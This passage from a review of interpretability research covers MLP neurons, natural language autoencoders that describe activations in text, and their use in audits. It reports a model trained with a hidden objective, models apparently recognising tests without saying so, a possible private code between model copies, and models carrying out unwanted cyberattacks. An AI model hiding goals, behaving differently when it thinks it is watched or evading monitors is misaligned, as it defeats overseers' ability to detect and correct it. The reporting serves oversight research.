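Even if neurons are readable, the residual stream still has no natural units. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that the stream probably uses something like superposition while MLP neurons do not. The stream needs compression much more, since it is narrower than an MLP's set of neurons and has to carry what all the earlier layers have added. Superposition everywhere would also create too much interference, and correcting the errors would probably take more resources than superposition saved. She also cites VPD, a method for splitting a model's weights into components, which finds fewer active components in MLPs than there are neurons.

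If she is right, a dictionary may still be the right tool for the residual stream, where Templeton and colleagues trained theirs. A list of the neurons that contributed to an activation there would describe it incompletely, because attention and the token's starting vector contribute too. The list could also run to tens of thousands of neurons.

In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) offers another reply, arguing that results like Goodfire's depend on the prompts researchers sample, whereas safety research is largely about unexpected behaviour on unusual prompts. Such cases barely change the average loss. If removing weak activations adds 10 to the loss on one token in a million, the average rises by only 0.00001. The objection is equally a reason for caution about dictionaries, which often lack latents for rare concepts.

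*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) found that explanations of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, were less complete and harder to interpret when based on single neurons than when based on principal components, which combine neurons. Cammarata attributes the messiness of early networks largely to flaws in their architecture, so this result has little bearing on current language models.

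The 2026 studies greatly weaken the claim that MLP neurons are unreadable, at least for strong activations in recent models. They provide weaker evidence about superposition, because a neuron can have a clear description even if its output vector overlaps with many others in the residual stream.

### Describing an activation in words

Unlike the neuron approach, natural language autoencoders (NLAs) keep the second model, but they replace the list of coefficients with text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues built NLAs at Anthropic and described them in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). Slava Chalnev independently developed a very similar method.

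An NLA consists of two modified copies of the language model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation h in place of one token's starting vector and writes a description z. The reconstructor contains only the layers up to the one that produced h. It reads z, takes its own activation at the last token and applies a linear map with an offset to produce a vector AR(z). Training minimises the average of

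‖h − AR(z)‖²

Gradients can train the reconstructor directly, but they cannot pass through the verbalizer's choice of words, so the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning. For the open models, it writes several descriptions of each activation, and training makes those with lower reconstruction error more likely.

This loss does not require the text to be readable or true, so the two copies of the model could in principle learn a private code. To discourage this, the researchers first trained both copies on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text before each activation. They also added a penalty to keep the verbalizer close to its starting behaviour. Training on the summaries alone gave reconstructions that explained 30% to 40% of the variance, and full training raised this to between 60% and 80%.

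NLAs keep the basic design of an SAE, including training without labels:

| | SAE | NLA |
|---|---|---|
| Code | A sparse list of coefficients | A few paragraphs of text |
| Encoder | A linear map and a nonlinear step | A copy of the language model |
| Decoder | A weighted sum of atoms | The model's earlier layers and a linear map |
| Score | Reconstruction error | Reconstruction error |

An NLA's text can describe combinations that no single latent covers, and nobody has to label thousands of latents before reading it. But an NLA has no fixed units that can be counted across a million passages, as a latent can, and it may word the same content differently each time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore had to search the descriptions for names of languages to find out when a model began to represent a foreign language. NLAs also lack an equivalent of the fixed connection strengths between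 transcoder latents.

Editing is less direct as well. With an SAE, changing one coefficient moves the activation along a known atom. With an NLA, researchers edit the description, reconstruct vectors from the old and new versions, and add the difference Δ to the activation:

h′ = h + α ‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength. The direction depends on the whole description, because the reconstructor is nonlinear. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the line break mentioned "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit theme to a mouse theme, and the model then often ended the next line with "mouse" or "house". This worked only about half the time, and some of the completions were odd.

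### Audit results and known errors

NLAs helped explain why early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the descriptions suggested that the model had treated the user as a native Russian speaker well before it wrote any Russian. This led the researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response.

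Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also reports a controlled test on the kind of model that Marks, Treutlein and others had trained to have a hidden objective. Automated auditors with a natural language autoencoder (NLA) found the objective in 12% to 15% of attempts without access to the model's training data. Auditors without an NLA succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. This is much closer to a fair comparison than the exercise with four human teams, because the auditors investigated the same model with and without the tool. Still, most attempts failed, and the test involved a single artificial objective.

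Researchers can also use the descriptions to look for signs that a model represents its situation as a test without writing so. The descriptions showed such signs in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions while coding, on 26% of problems in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and in less than 1% of real conversations. Nobody can check whether these figures are correct, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate fell when they made test prompts more realistic, as one would expect if the descriptions were detecting something real.

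NLA descriptions also contain invented details. The description of the rabbit couplet quoted a line about a white jacket that was not in the prompt. Such errors usually fit the theme of the text. For example, a description may name the wrong king from a dynasty the text discusses. Claims that recur over several neighbouring tokens are more often true. The training objective partly explains the invented details, because it rewards a specific but false detail if that detail brings the reconstruction closer to h. Anthropic's researchers therefore read the descriptions for themes and look for confirmation from other methods.

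Invented claims about the model's reasoning are harder to catch than invented quotations. For this reason, *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a study from outside Anthropic, uses the words "plausible" and "implausible" instead of "true" and "false". An NLA also writes hundreds of tokens for each activation, so running it on every token of a long transcript is impractical.

*Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (Feng, 2026) describes a newer method, which trains a language model to write passages whose activations point in a given direction. Researchers can check a passage immediately by running the original model on it. The passages matched held-out activations better than an NLA's text did, and they activated 89% of held-out SAE latents. A person still has to work out what the passages have in common, which makes the method less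 convenient than an NLA. It can also be used with a dictionary, to find examples for latents that are rarely active in ordinary text.

### Where research effort is moving

Anthropic's interpretability team, which produced many of the largest dictionaries and attribution graphs, had long aimed to explain models fully by dividing them into interpretable components. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

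One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their answers may reveal less. Jack Lindsey, who leads the work described in the update, gives Claude Mythos 5.2 as an example and cites a similar report from OpenAI about GPT-6 Astra. Another reason is that models have done things their developers did not want, including cyberattacks on real systems, and investigators need to find out why. Anthropic already runs production monitors based on methods that turn activations into text, though Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

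Google DeepMind's team described a similar move away from complete reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). These decisions show that two leading teams expect quicker results from other work. They are weaker evidence about whether a complete decomposition is possible, because urgent safety problems would be a reason to postpone a long project even if it were likely to succeed.
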